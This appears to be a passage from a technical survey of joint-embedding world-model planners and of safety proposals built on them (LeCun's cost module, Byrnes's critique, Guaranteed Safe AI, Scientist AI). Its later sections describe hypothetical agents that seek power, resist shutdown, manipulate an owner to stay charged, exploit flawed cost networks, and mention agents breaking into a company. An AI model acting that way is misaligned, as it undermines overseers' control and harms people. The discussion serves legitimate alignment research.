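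Freezing the encoder would stop the codes from moving, but it wouldn't restore Ring and Orseau's result. Random network distillation rewards the error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. Although that prediction target never changes, the method still did badly in Jarrett and colleagues' maze when the agent could summon the random pixels itself. Azar and colleagues checked separately what their agent had learned by training a readout to recover the true state of a simulated world from the agent's latent state. They kept the readout's gradients away from the agent so that the check couldn't affect what the agent learned. The check needs the true state as a label, which is available in a simulator, but an intrinsic objective was supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

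## The view behind joint-embedding planners: measure the distance to a goal image in latent space

With Plan2Explore, researchers could put off choosing a task, but they still had to write a reward function for it eventually. Researchers who build joint-embedding planners think an image of the goal can replace the reward function. Their agent learns one world model from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or a specified task. To have the agent move a block to a marked corner, someone photographs the block there, and the agent searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the photograph in latent space.

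Specifying a task with a goal image requires no labels and no further training. Dreamer 4, by contrast, needs labelled examples of each new task, and a reward head can miss the event it is meant to detect. The recordings used to train the world model needn't come from an expert either. Maes and colleagues require only that LeWorldModel's recordings cover enough of what can happen in the environment. And because the planner changes only the actions, not the networks, it can't lower its cost by changing what the codes mean.

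### Predicting codes instead of pixels

The world model behind these planners is a JEPA, an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 as one part of a larger design for autonomous machines. Training reduces the squared difference between the predictor's forecast and the latent state of the real next image:

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

This loss does not require reconstructing the pixels, so the encoder can discard details such as the grain of the tabletop. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give this as the main advantage over models that generate video, which have to account for every pixel whether or not it matters to the task.

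Maes and colleagues tested the idea by adding a decoder and a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel. Its success rate on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, fell from 96 to 86 per cent. DreamerV2, by contrast, needed its image gradients, probably because it had no equivalent of the separate training term that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states informative.

A JEPA needs such a term because the same encoder produces both the forecast's input and its target. Suppose the forecast is (2.5, 1) and the next image's latent state is (3, 1), for a loss of 0.25. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by 0.1, the loss drops to 0.0025, though the model predicts the blocks no better than before. In the limit, the encoder gives every image the same latent state, which is called representation collapse, and the loss is 0. The photograph of the block in the corner would then have the same latent state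 as a picture of an empty table, so every plan would have a distance of 0 to the goal and appear to succeed.

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, encountered this problem when they trained LeWorldModel on Push-T without its protective term. Linear readouts of the block's and pusher's positions from the latent states explained none of the variation in either. With the term, the readouts explained 95 per cent of the variation for the block and 80 per cent for the pusher.

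### Keeping the codes apart

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to freeze the encoder. DINO-WM, a planner from 2024, freezes DINOv2, an image network pretrained on more than 100 million pictures, and trains only a predictor on top. The targets are then fixed, so they can't collapse. V-JEPA 2-AC, from 2025, does the same with an encoder pretrained on video. But the planner can use only the information the frozen encoder keeps. DINO-WM's latent states are also large, at about 200 vectors per image compared with one for LeWorldModel.

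PLDM trains its encoder from scratch and adds penalties to the loss. Two of them come from an earlier method for learning image representations and apply to a batch of latent states:

variance penalty = average over coordinates j of max(0, 1 − std(zⱼ))

covariance penalty = average over pairs i ≠ j of cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

A coordinate with the same value for every image in the batch has a standard deviation of 0 and a variance penalty of 1. The penalty falls to 0.6 at a standard deviation of 0.4 and to 0 at 1 or above. The variance penalty alone would let the encoder copy one useful number, such as the block's horizontal position, into all of its coordinates. The covariance penalty prevents this by penalizing coordinates that rise and fall together.

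An encoder could also do very well by storing the tablecloth and ignoring the block if each recording of the arm used a different cloth. The cloth's colour would vary across the batch, which satisfies the variance penalty, and would stay the same within each recording, which makes it perfectly predictable. PLDM's remaining terms address this by encouraging the latent state to vary within each recording, keeping successive states close together, and training a small network to predict the action from two successive states. MuDreamer also predicts actions this way to filter out a distracting background.

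Terver and colleagues measured how much each training loss term contributes in Two Rooms, a navigation task in which an agent has to find the door between two rooms. Their version moves the wall at random. The full system reached its goal in 97 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent without the action-prediction term. Removing either the variance or the covariance term lowered the success rate by roughly 50 percentage points, and removing the term that keeps successive states close lowered it by about 35.

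All of this leaves PLDM with seven loss terms and six weights to set. LeWorldModel replaces the penalties with a single one, SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing 192 dimensions at once for this shape is hard, so SIGReg draws random directions u, projects the batch Z onto each, and tests the resulting single column of numbers h = Zu:

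SIGReg(Z) = average over 1,024 directions of T(Zu)

The Cramér–Wold theorem implies that a distribution whose projections are all standard Gaussians is itself an isotropic Gaussian. The test T compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by the average of e^(ith) over its projected values h, for each t. For a standard Gaussian this average is e^(−t²/2), or 0.135 at t = 2. If the encoder has collapsed and every image projects to 0, the average is 1, and the squared difference at t = 2 is (1 − 0.135)² ≈ 0.75. Only a spread-out batch can bring the difference to zero at all values of t. The total loss is the prediction loss plus λ times SIGReg, and λ is the only weight that needs tuning. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate stayed above 80 per cent for every λ between 0.01 and 0.2.

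SIGReg's results can depend heavily on its weight. When Terver and colleagues used it to learn features for sorting small photographs into ten classes, the best weight gave 91 per cent accuracy, and a weight a hundred times smaller gave 27 per cent. SIGReg pushes latent states to fill the whole latent space, even when the environment is very simple. Maes and colleagues suspect this is why LeWorldModel did worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM in Two-Room, where a dot's position is almost all there is to encode. SIGReg also doesn't stop the encoder from representing only things that stay fixed within a recording, such as the tablecloth, because it compares different recordings at the same moment and doesn't constrain how a state changes over time.

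### One planning cycle with the block

The planner minimises the familiar goal-image cost:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z*‖²,

where H is the number of predictions in a plan. To follow one cycle by hand, suppose a latent state has only two numbers. The encoder turns the photograph of the block in the corner into z* = (3, 1) and the live camera image into (0, 0).

The planner samples candidate plans, and the predictor forecasts the latent state where each one ends. One plan pushes the block firmly from the left and ends at (2.5, 0.5), so its squared distance to the goal is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A gentler push ends at (1, 1), with a squared distance of 4. A third plan misses the block and moves the arm away from its position in the goal photograph. It ends at (0, −1), with a squared distance of 13, which is worse than the 10 for doing nothing. The planner keeps the plans that end closest to the goal, samples new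 ones around them, and repeats. After the last round, it has a plan with a forecast of (2.9, 1) and a squared distance of 0.01.

The arm carries out the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the encoder maps it to (2, 0.8). The real cost is 1.04, because the block slid less far than predicted. The agent gets no separate signal of this error. It starts its search again from the new encoding and, in the second cycle, pushes the block the rest of the way.

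LeWorldModel replans less often than many controllers. Each of its five predictions covers five environment steps, so a plan spans 25 steps, and the agent carries out all 25 before it observes the environment again. With the usual limit of 50 steps per trial, it plans twice.

### Low energy: this could follow from that

Terver and colleagues describe training and planning with one quantity, which they call energy. An energy-based model assigns a number to a combination of things, low if they go together and high if they don't. For a JEPA, the combination is an image x, an action a and a later image x′:

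E(x, x′, a) = ‖pred(enc(x), a) − enc(x′)‖²

Training lowers the energy of combinations that occurred in the recordings, and the terms against collapse keep it from being low for every combination. Maes and colleagues checked this by altering recorded episodes. The energy rose significantly in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when the object changed colour.

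Planning uses the same energy but keeps the current image and the goal photograph fixed. The planner searches for the actions that make the photograph the most plausible outcome. Low energy means that, according to the model, these actions lead to a scene compatible with the goal. An energy of 0.5 is only meaningful in comparison with the energies of other plans, and the planner returns the lowest-energy plan even when no plan can reach the goal.

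Training with a latent distance doesn't guarantee that the same distance will work for planning. Training compares a predicted latent state with the one that followed, usually a fraction of a second later. It never compares a block 10 centimetres from the goal corner with one 20 centimetres away, so the loss doesn't require the nearer block to have a smaller latent distance to the goal. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

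Terver and colleagues also change the formula. Instead of scoring only the last forecast, they add up the distances to the goal along the whole rollout:

E_plan = Σ ‖z* − ẑₜ‖, summed over t = 1 to H

If one plan passes through distances of 3, 2 and 0 and another through 1, 1 and 0, the final-state cost is the same for both, while the sums of 5 and 2 favour the quicker one. Using the sum raised the success rate in Two Rooms by 8 percentage points, even though the agent there often has to move away from its goal to get through the door. The sum gives a useful score even to plans whose last forecasts are unreliable, and Terver and colleagues suggest that this makes the search more robust to compounding errors.

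### Success rates, and how far ahead the goals lie

Researchers mostly test these planners in simulators, taking the start and the goal image from the same recorded episode. The goal is the frame 25 steps after the start, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it. Goals chosen this way are always reachable, but they are also close to the start. The 25 steps last 2.5 seconds in Push-T, which runs at 10 steps a second, and 1.25 seconds in Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube.

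On Push-T, Maes and colleagues report success rates of 96 per cent for LeWorldModel, 92 for DINO-WM and 78 for PLDM, averaged over three training runs with 50 episodes each. LeWorldModel was also ahead on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, and slightly behind DINO-WM on Cube. PLDM may be better than its score suggests. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings of its weights on Push-T and used the best one for every task, but that setting gives no weight to the action-prediction term that proved indispensable in Two Rooms.

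LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM is two episodes in 50. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the published LeWorldModel and obtained the same 96 per cent on the original episodes, but between 85 and 87 per cent on other sets. The choice of episodes therefore affects the score more than the choice between the two systems. This outside check is useful because Randall Balestriero is an author of LeWorldModel, LeWAM, SIGReg, and Terver and colleagues' library.

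Planning speed separates the systems more clearly. LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, and it succeeded far more often on Push-T and Cube when Maes and colleagues gave both the same amount of computation. DINO-WM also plans in latent space, so the 48-fold figure measures the saving from smaller latent states, not the saving over a model that generates pixels. Counting predictions gives some idea of the latter. One Push-T plan takes 45,000 predictions, from 300 candidates over 30 rounds with 5 predictions per candidate in each round. LeWorldModel predicts 192 numbers each time, while a pixel model working at the same resolution would have to produce a colour image of about 150,000 numbers.

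Controlling real robots is harder than controlling simulated ones. Fu and colleagues identify V-JEPA 2-AC as the JEPA that plans on physical robots, and note that DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel have controlled only simulated ones. V-JEPA 2-AC's frozen video encoder helps explain this difference, since it was already trained on a wide variety of real scenes and doesn't have to learn visual features from a few hours of robot recordings.

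### LeWAM: start from what a policy would do

A planner that samples its first candidates from a wide Gaussian over all possible movements wastes most of them. With one arm and a flat table, enough candidates still hit the block. Controlling two arms that pass an object between them takes 14 numbers per step, and almost no random plan touches anything. The objective then can't guide the search, because all plans that miss the object get equally bad scores.

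LeWAM, the system that Fu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains a policy together with the world model and uses it to propose plans. The policy learns by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into actions. For a recorded action A, training draws a noise value ε and a number s between 0 and 1, mixes the two, and asks the network for the velocity that leads from noise to action:

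input = (1 − s)ε + sA, target = A − ε

If the recorded push is 4, the noise is −2 and s is 0.5, the input is 1 and the target is 6. After training, the network can start from fresh noise and follow the velocities it predicts to reach an action, and different noise gives different actions. This matters when a task has two solutions. In a test with two doors, half of the demonstrations went through each door. The flow-matching policy used both, while a policy trained to output a single best guess favoured one door and sometimes ran into the wall.

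The policy receives the latent states of the current and recent images, the goal embedding and the number of steps left. To plan, LeWAM samples five actions from the policy for each candidate, predicts the resulting latent state, and repeats this from the predicted state until the plan is complete. It then improves all the candidates with five steps of gradient descent on the latent objective, with a small penalty for deviating from the policy's proposals. It executes the first five actions of the candidate with the lowest objective value, then plans again.

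LeWAM succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials on average across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. Goals were 25 steps away, except in Two-Room, where they were 100 steps away. On Transport, the two-armed task, LeWAM succeeded in 83.3 per cent of trials and LeWorldModel in 2.8 per cent. LeWAM also produced a plan in about 20 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 for LeWorldModel on the same hardware. Fu and colleagues then moved the goals further away, starting each trial from the first frame of a recording. The table gives success rates in per cent.

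| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 68.7 | 94.7 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Cube | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 82.0 |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window, buttons) | 44.7 | 82.7 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Puzzle (pressing buttons) | 10.0 | 74.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

LeWorldModel loses almost all its skill on Push-T once the goal is ten seconds away. LeWAM keeps much of its skill, except on Puzzle, where its success rate had already dropped to 14 per cent at 50 steps. Maes and colleagues had named short horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel and suggested planning at several levels, with subgoals, to address this.

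Most of LeWAM's success on these four tasks comes from its policy, which learned to reproduce the recorded actions that led to a given image. Planning with the latent cost makes corrections. Fu and colleagues ran the policy without planning, with goals 25 steps away, and it reached 86.7 per cent. Planning raised that to 91.5. Nearly all of the gain came from Push-T, which went from 85.3 to 98.7, and Scene, which went from 88.0 to 93.3. Cube was already at 100 and Puzzle barely changed. The tests suit such a policy because their goals come from recordings made in the same way as its training data. Reaching a goal that nobody has demonstrated would depend more on the world model.

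The corrections also depend on the shape of the latent space. In a separate comparison on Push-T, planning added 14.7 points with SIGReg and only 2.7 without it. Readouts located the block fairly well in both cases, so a latent state can contain the right information and still give a poor distance.

Fu and colleagues' trials on a physical robot provide little evidence about goal images, because the robot ran the policy directly, without a goal image or planner. The policy succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts at three tasks, such as stacking one roll of tape on another. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 35.

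### What the photograph leaves out

The agent needs an image of the goal before it can pursue it. In the benchmarks, this image comes from a recording. For a task on a real table, a person may have to do the task once by hand to get the image, or find one that is close enough. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which describes a different system also called LeWAM, lists the need for a goal at the time of acting among the weaknesses of its planning method.

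A goal image also shows the whole scene without marking which parts matter to the task. Fu and colleagues found an example in the Cube benchmark, where the original success test checked only whether the cube lay within 4 centimetres of its target. In many episodes the cube hardly moves in 25 steps, so an agent that did nothing passed 42.7 per cent of the time. When they also required the gripper to end within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal image, that rate fell to 2.7 per cent. This stricter test suits a benchmark, but someone who photographs a cube on a shelf probably cares only about the cube, and specifying that requires a rule outside the latent space.

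A goal image also doesn't specify the route. A cost on the final latent state is the same for a gentle push and a violent one if both end in the same place. Adding up distances along the way, as Terver and colleagues do, favours fast routes, but that preference comes from the formula rather than the image. LeWAM needs the number of remaining steps as a separate input for a similar reason. A single image also can't express "either of these two corners" or "leave it there for an hour", though a designer could handle the two corners by using two images and taking the smaller distance.

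Side effects are the most awkward case. The objective doesn't penalize the arm for knocking over something outside the frame, but anything inside the frame counts, whether or not anyone meant it to. Suppose a person photographs the block in its corner as the goal image and later sets a cup of coffee on the table. The goal image shows no cup, so if the encoder represents the cup, the planner can reduce the latent distance to the goal by pushing the cup out of view.

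## Proposals for general AI: hard-wired costs, guardrails and safety specifications on a world model

A goal image can't express a general rule against side effects such as spilling a cup of coffee. Yann LeCun's design for autonomous machines, which includes the joint-embedding architecture, provides for such rules with a module that assigns a cost to each of the agent's latent states and that learning can't change. He meant the design for machines that might one day be as capable as people, so someone would have to write a cost that stays right in situations nobody has foreseen, which is much harder than writing one that keeps a robot arm on a table.

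### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper without experiments, describes an agent with six modules. One of them, the cost module, has two parts.

| Module | What it does | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor signals into a latent state | Yes |
| World model | Predicts later states and fills in what the sensors miss | Yes |
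| Cost: intrinsic cost | Scores a state for immediate "discomfort" | No |
| Cost: critic | Predicts later values of the intrinsic cost | Yes |
| Actor | Searches for low-cost actions, or acts directly through a policy | The policy does |
| Short-term memory | Keeps past and predicted states with their costs | It mainly stores |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | Yes, by a method LeCun leaves open |

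The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-2, it plans in the usual way, with the actor searching for actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost:

F = Σ C(sₜ), summed over the states in the plan

The modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change F and adjust all the actions together. LeCun notes that Mode-2 is model-predictive control with a learned model and a learned cost.

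In Mode-1, a policy network maps the latent state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun includes this mode because the agent has only one world model, and planning a task occupies all of it. The agent can train the policy on its plans, and the policy then produces similar actions without planning.

### A cost that can't learn and a critic that can

The cost of a latent state, whether the agent perceives that state or only predicts it, has two parts, each a weighted sum:

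C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)  and  TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Each intrinsic term gives the agent one drive. LeCun suggests robot versions of pain and hunger, which would measure things like excessive force and a low battery. He also suggests a drive to stand up and walk, a liking for human company and praise, and a dislike of human pain. To vary the data that train the world model, he adds curiosity and a drive to have an observable effect on the world. These last two resemble the intrinsic objectives of Plan2Explore and the empowerment agents, but here they are terms in a larger sum.

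The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost from earlier states. Suppose the arm jams the block against a raised edge, and the memory holds intrinsic costs of 0, 0 and 5 for three successive states. To teach the critic to look two steps ahead, training pairs the earliest state with the latest cost and minimises

loss = (IC(sₜ₊₂) − TC(sₜ))².

If the critic's estimate for the earliest state was 1, the loss is (5 − 1)² = 16, and training raises the estimate. The actor can then avoid the jam even if it plans only one step ahead. Dreamer's critic has the same role, but it learns from rewards from the environment. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is a function inside the agent, so the agent needs no external reward signal. A designer has to either write that function or train it and then freeze it.

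LeCun insists that neither learning nor anyone outside may modify the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction. But this protection is limited, because the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. Suppose one plan forces the block into its corner, with an overload cost of 3 and no remaining task cost, while a gentler plan has no overload cost and a remaining task cost of 2. With both weights at 1, the agent chooses the gentler plan. If the configurator halves the weight on overload, the forceful plan has a total cost of 1.5 and the agent chooses it instead, although the overload term hasn't changed.

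*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post about the design, identifies the configurator as the only place where people could change the agent's motivations. It notes LeCun's suggestion that the configurator might only set the weights of a few fixed drives, which would make the agent easier to predict and control. Even then, an important safety term needs a minimum weight, or the configurator could set its weight to zero.

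### Guardrails and the case for safety by design

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* included violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun developed this idea under the name objective-driven AI. A task objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from what the user asked for. Guardrail objectives are fixed terms that apply to every task, such as a high cost for swinging a knife near a person.

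LeCun contrasts such planners with language models. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the two discuss how developers correct a language model by training it on good answers. LeCun objects that there are infinitely many questions, so some will always fall outside the training set, and the model may answer those with nonsense. A planner doesn't need a trained response for every situation, because it evaluates its costs for each plan. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than by fine-tuning.

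Such an agent is steerable because the user's target enters the computation directly, and safe because every plan has to pass the guardrails. This is an advantage over a system whose limits are only learned behaviors. But the advantage depends on the guardrails correctly scoring plans that nobody anticipated. A learned guardrail can fail on situations unlike its training examples, just as fine-tuning fails on questions unlike its own.

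The guarantee also covers only Mode-2. A policy trained to imitate safe plans acts without computing the cost of its current action, so it may act badly in situations those plans never covered. Even in Mode-2, if the guardrail is only one term in a summed cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. To exclude a plan regardless of its benefits, the designer has to make the guardrail a hard limit and have the planner discard any plan that exceeds it.

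LeCun's 2022 paper also argues for specifying objectives because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change, whereas a designer who programs a behaviour has to foresee those conditions. The same flexibility helps the agent satisfy a badly written objective in ways the designer did not intend.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop these ideas at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It is targeting industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. AMI Labs says its planned systems will understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and be "controllable and safe".

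The published results support the planning part of that description better than the safety part. The joint-embedding planners have no hard-wired drives, so their success rates don't show whether guardrails work. At a conference in June, LeCun said that human-level systems would not arrive next year.

He still sees little danger. In the *Learning Abstractions* interview, he says that people will remain the bosses of AI systems and tell them what to work on, even when the systems solve problems better than they do. Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with rogue agents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published on 1 October. In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that such incidents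 are "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

OpenAI's agents don't use LeCun's architecture, so the incident doesn't test it. But his diagnosis raises a problem for his proposal. If those agents did what they were asked and still attacked an outside company, then following an objective faithfully isn't enough for safety. A planner with fixed costs would need a guardrail against that kind of action, and someone would have to anticipate the need for it. The remedies he offers in the interview, better containment and oversight, don't depend on the agent's objective.

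### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published the most detailed criticism of the cost module, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts much of the architecture and thinks it could lead to kind, controllable machines. But he argues that nobody knows what intrinsic cost would produce them, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce the opposite.

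Hard-wired costs for hunger, pain and curiosity can give an agent reason to seek power over people. An agent that wants almost anything has reason to stay in operation, gain resources and prevent others from changing its goals, a tendency that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose an agent's cost function assigns 10 to a flat battery and 0.2 to the effort of persuading its owner to hand over the charger. If its world model gives a 10 per cent chance that the owner won't recharge it, the expected cost of relying on the owner is 1, so the agent will persuade the owner to hand over the charger, although no term in its cost function mentions power over people. A cost for pain has the same effect if people might cause the pain, and a cost for curiosity does if people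 might not supply enough that is new.

Removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals have the same side effect. For example, an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell benefits from more laboratory time and from not being switched off.

Byrnes argues that treating the agent well wouldn't solve the problem either. People with ordinary needs make good colleagues because they also have drives towards kindness and friendship. A person without those drives may return kindness only while it benefits them. The agent therefore needs a cost term that makes human welfare matter for its own sake.

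LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about such a term, so Byrnes works out a version. In it, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby feel joy, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The score is a weighted average of these ratings, with positive weights on the first four and a negative weight on pain. Engineers train a network to predict the score, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

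Byrnes then imagines that the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it deliriously. This scene would score as high as possible on company, interaction, joy and praise, and as low as possible on pain. He doesn't claim that the agent would necessarily do this. He doesn't seek heroin, although his brain would reward it. What the agent seeks depends on what its critic predicts will be good, based on past experience. The example shows that a scene can score very well and still defeat the purpose of the score, and he sees no strong reason to expect the agent to avoid such cases.

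His technical argument is that two networks have to generalise far beyond their training data. The frozen score network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent searches for the inputs to both networks, which makes errors much more dangerous than if situations arrived at random.

In Byrnes's example for the score network, the agent enjoys films of happy people and starts to edit its own. It discovers that certain textures make a film extremely pleasing, because the frozen network wrongly gives them a very high score. For the critic, the danger comes from new plans. Suppose one plan in a million is bad but the critic greatly underestimates its cost. An agent that follows routine will almost never meet such a plan, but an agent that considers ten million plans can expect to meet ten, and they will be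 near the top of its list. This is model exploitation directed at the cost function instead of the predictor. Byrnes writes that such a plan would look to the agent like a clever solution.

A penalty on unfamiliar plans might keep the agent in situations where its networks are reliable. Dreamer 4 does something similar by penalizing departures from human play. Byrnes thinks the idea has promise, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning, making new connections and doing research. Imitating people is a sensible limit in Minecraft, where people have already done the tasks, but it would poorly suit an agent meant to invent something.

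The part about control over people requires an agent that predicts what people will do and plans over long periods. A planner that looks 2.5 seconds ahead on Push-T does neither, so this part doesn't apply to today's joint-embedding planners. It does apply to the machine LeCun describes, which would have a model of people and plan at several time scales. The argument about generalisation requires only a learned cost and a search that is good at finding errors in that cost.

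### Replies to the objection

One reply to this criticism is that LeCun's paper is a sketch, and every module in it needs more work than a few sentences. Byrnes anticipates this reply and compares the project to a plan for breeding an intelligent new species that leaves for later how to make it care about people. If researchers solve everything except the intrinsic cost, he argues, they may learn how to build capable agents that are indifferent to human welfare but not how to build kind ones. How urgent this is depends on how close the rest of the architecture is to working, and existing planners are still far from the long-horizon planning it needs. The reply excuses the paper from offering a solution, but it doesn't support the claim that systems built this way will be controllable and safe.

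A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the intrinsic cost would read latent states, not raw video, and that these might be a better input because a good latent state already separates a person from the texture of the picture. Byrnes answered that the score network might then generalise better, but that it would still make errors and labelling would become harder. Raters can judge a video frame, but a latent state also contains how the agent is thinking about the scene. If someone in the scene were physically comfortable but mentally distressed, the right label would depend on which of these the agent was attending to. He also asked how a fixed cost can read latent codes that keep changing as the world model learns.

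*Safety Implications* replies that explicit planning makes an agent easier to inspect than a network that maps inputs directly to actions, which has no plan to check. The agent takes an action because it predicts that the action leads to a low-cost state, so the plan explains the behaviour. If people can decode the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent carries it out.

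This advantage shrinks in Mode-1, which has no plan. It depends on decoding, and to train the readouts, researchers would have to know in advance which catastrophes to look for. *Safety Implications* also warns that if engineers train the modules together, the world model or configurator may start to make its own decisions, and the plan would then no longer fully explain the agent's behaviour. The post expects the agent's safety to depend on how its parts interact, which designers can't predict, so it puts more weight on testing finished systems. It cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each further "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent would therefore cost a hundred times as much, and every developer would have to be willing to pay.

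Roman Leventov proposed changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which grew out of comments on Byrnes's post. H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of LeCun's world model, whose higher levels make slower and more abstract predictions. In the comments, Leventov suggests networks that translate the latent states into readable text. He also treats immutability as a matter of degree, since engineers can replace a fixed module between versions. The higher levels could learn just as slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, so that the cost, the translators and people's understanding could keep up.

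That would ease the problem of changing codes, but the agent would be slow to form new abstract ideas, which is much of what LeCun wants it for. Leventov admits he doesn't know how to train the translators alongside the critic, though he considers it a solvable engineering problem. Slow learning also doesn't fix a cost that was wrong from the start, though it gives people more time to notice the error.

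### Guaranteed Safe AI: a specification that a verifier checks

These proposals all attach the objective to latent states and then try to make it reliable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, instead calls for a world model that people can read. The model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, with a certificate that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

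Suppose the arm's gripper is 30 centimetres from the edge of the table and must stay at least 5 centimetres away under the specification. In the world model, each push moves the gripper by the commanded distance, give or take 1 centimetre. A plan with three pushes towards the edge, totalling 20 centimetres, leaves the gripper 30 − 20 − 3 = 7 centimetres away in the worst case, so it passes. Adding a fourth push of 2 centimetres reduces the worst case to 4 centimetres, so the verifier rejects the plan. The proof covers every error that the model allows, whereas a cross-entropy planner would have scored a single forecast for each plan.

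The planner can't exploit an odd value in a learned cost network, because the specification is a statement about distance in centimetres, but it can still exploit an inaccurate world model. If someone spills water on the table and each push can be off by 3 centimetres, the three pushes could leave the gripper 1 centimetre from the edge. The real arm would then break the rule even though the proof is valid for the model.

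The approach therefore needs world models that people can read and audit, and that are accurate and estimate their own uncertainty accurately. Engineers can write such a model for a robot arm on a table, but nobody has one for an agent that trades, writes software and talks to people, and a JEPA's 192 unlabelled numbers can't replace it. The specification is equally hard to write. "Do not harm people" has no accepted mathematical form, so this approach also lacks the cost term that Byrnes found missing. The proofs also become harder as the system and the horizon grow.

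An engineer can start with a narrow system whose harms can be measured as physical quantities, such as voltage or distance, and benefit from a guarantee about that system alone. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the necessary tools through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. In 2026 the approach was still at the research stage for systems as general as the agents LeCun proposes.

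### Scientist AI: a world model without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also proposed building a system without goals. Fortune (2026) describes his Scientist AI as meant mainly to understand the world rather than act in it. Its training would reward truthful answers based on transparent, probabilistic reasoning, and it wouldn't try to please or persuade anyone. Bengio argues that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, and that a system without goals is much less prone to manipulation and strategic deception.

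*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a design with two parts. A world model produces theories to explain the data, and a second part answers questions by weighing those theories, so that its answers reflect its uncertainty. A person or another AI system can then ask how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high.

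Suppose the arm plans to push the block past a cup of coffee. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.7, the cup is heavy and the chance of a spill is 2 per cent. Under another, with a weight of 0.3, the cup is light and the chance is 50 per cent. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16. If the limit is 5 per cent, the system blocks the push. A guard that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it. Hibbard's agent has the same weakness because it relies on a single program.

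The objective is now a question in words, such as "will this spill the coffee?", so no designer has to write a function on latent codes. People can change and criticise it more easily. Someone still has to decide which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept. The system also has to understand the question as people mean it. This is Hibbard's matching problem again, but with a learned language model to help.

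A system that only answers questions can't move the block, so its main use as a safeguard is to check an agent that has goals. Byrnes's worry about search applies here too. If the agent proposes thousands of plans until one passes, it will tend to find plans whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates. Averaging over many theories should make such errors rarer, because a plan has to look safe under most of them, but it can't help with a danger that no theory includes.

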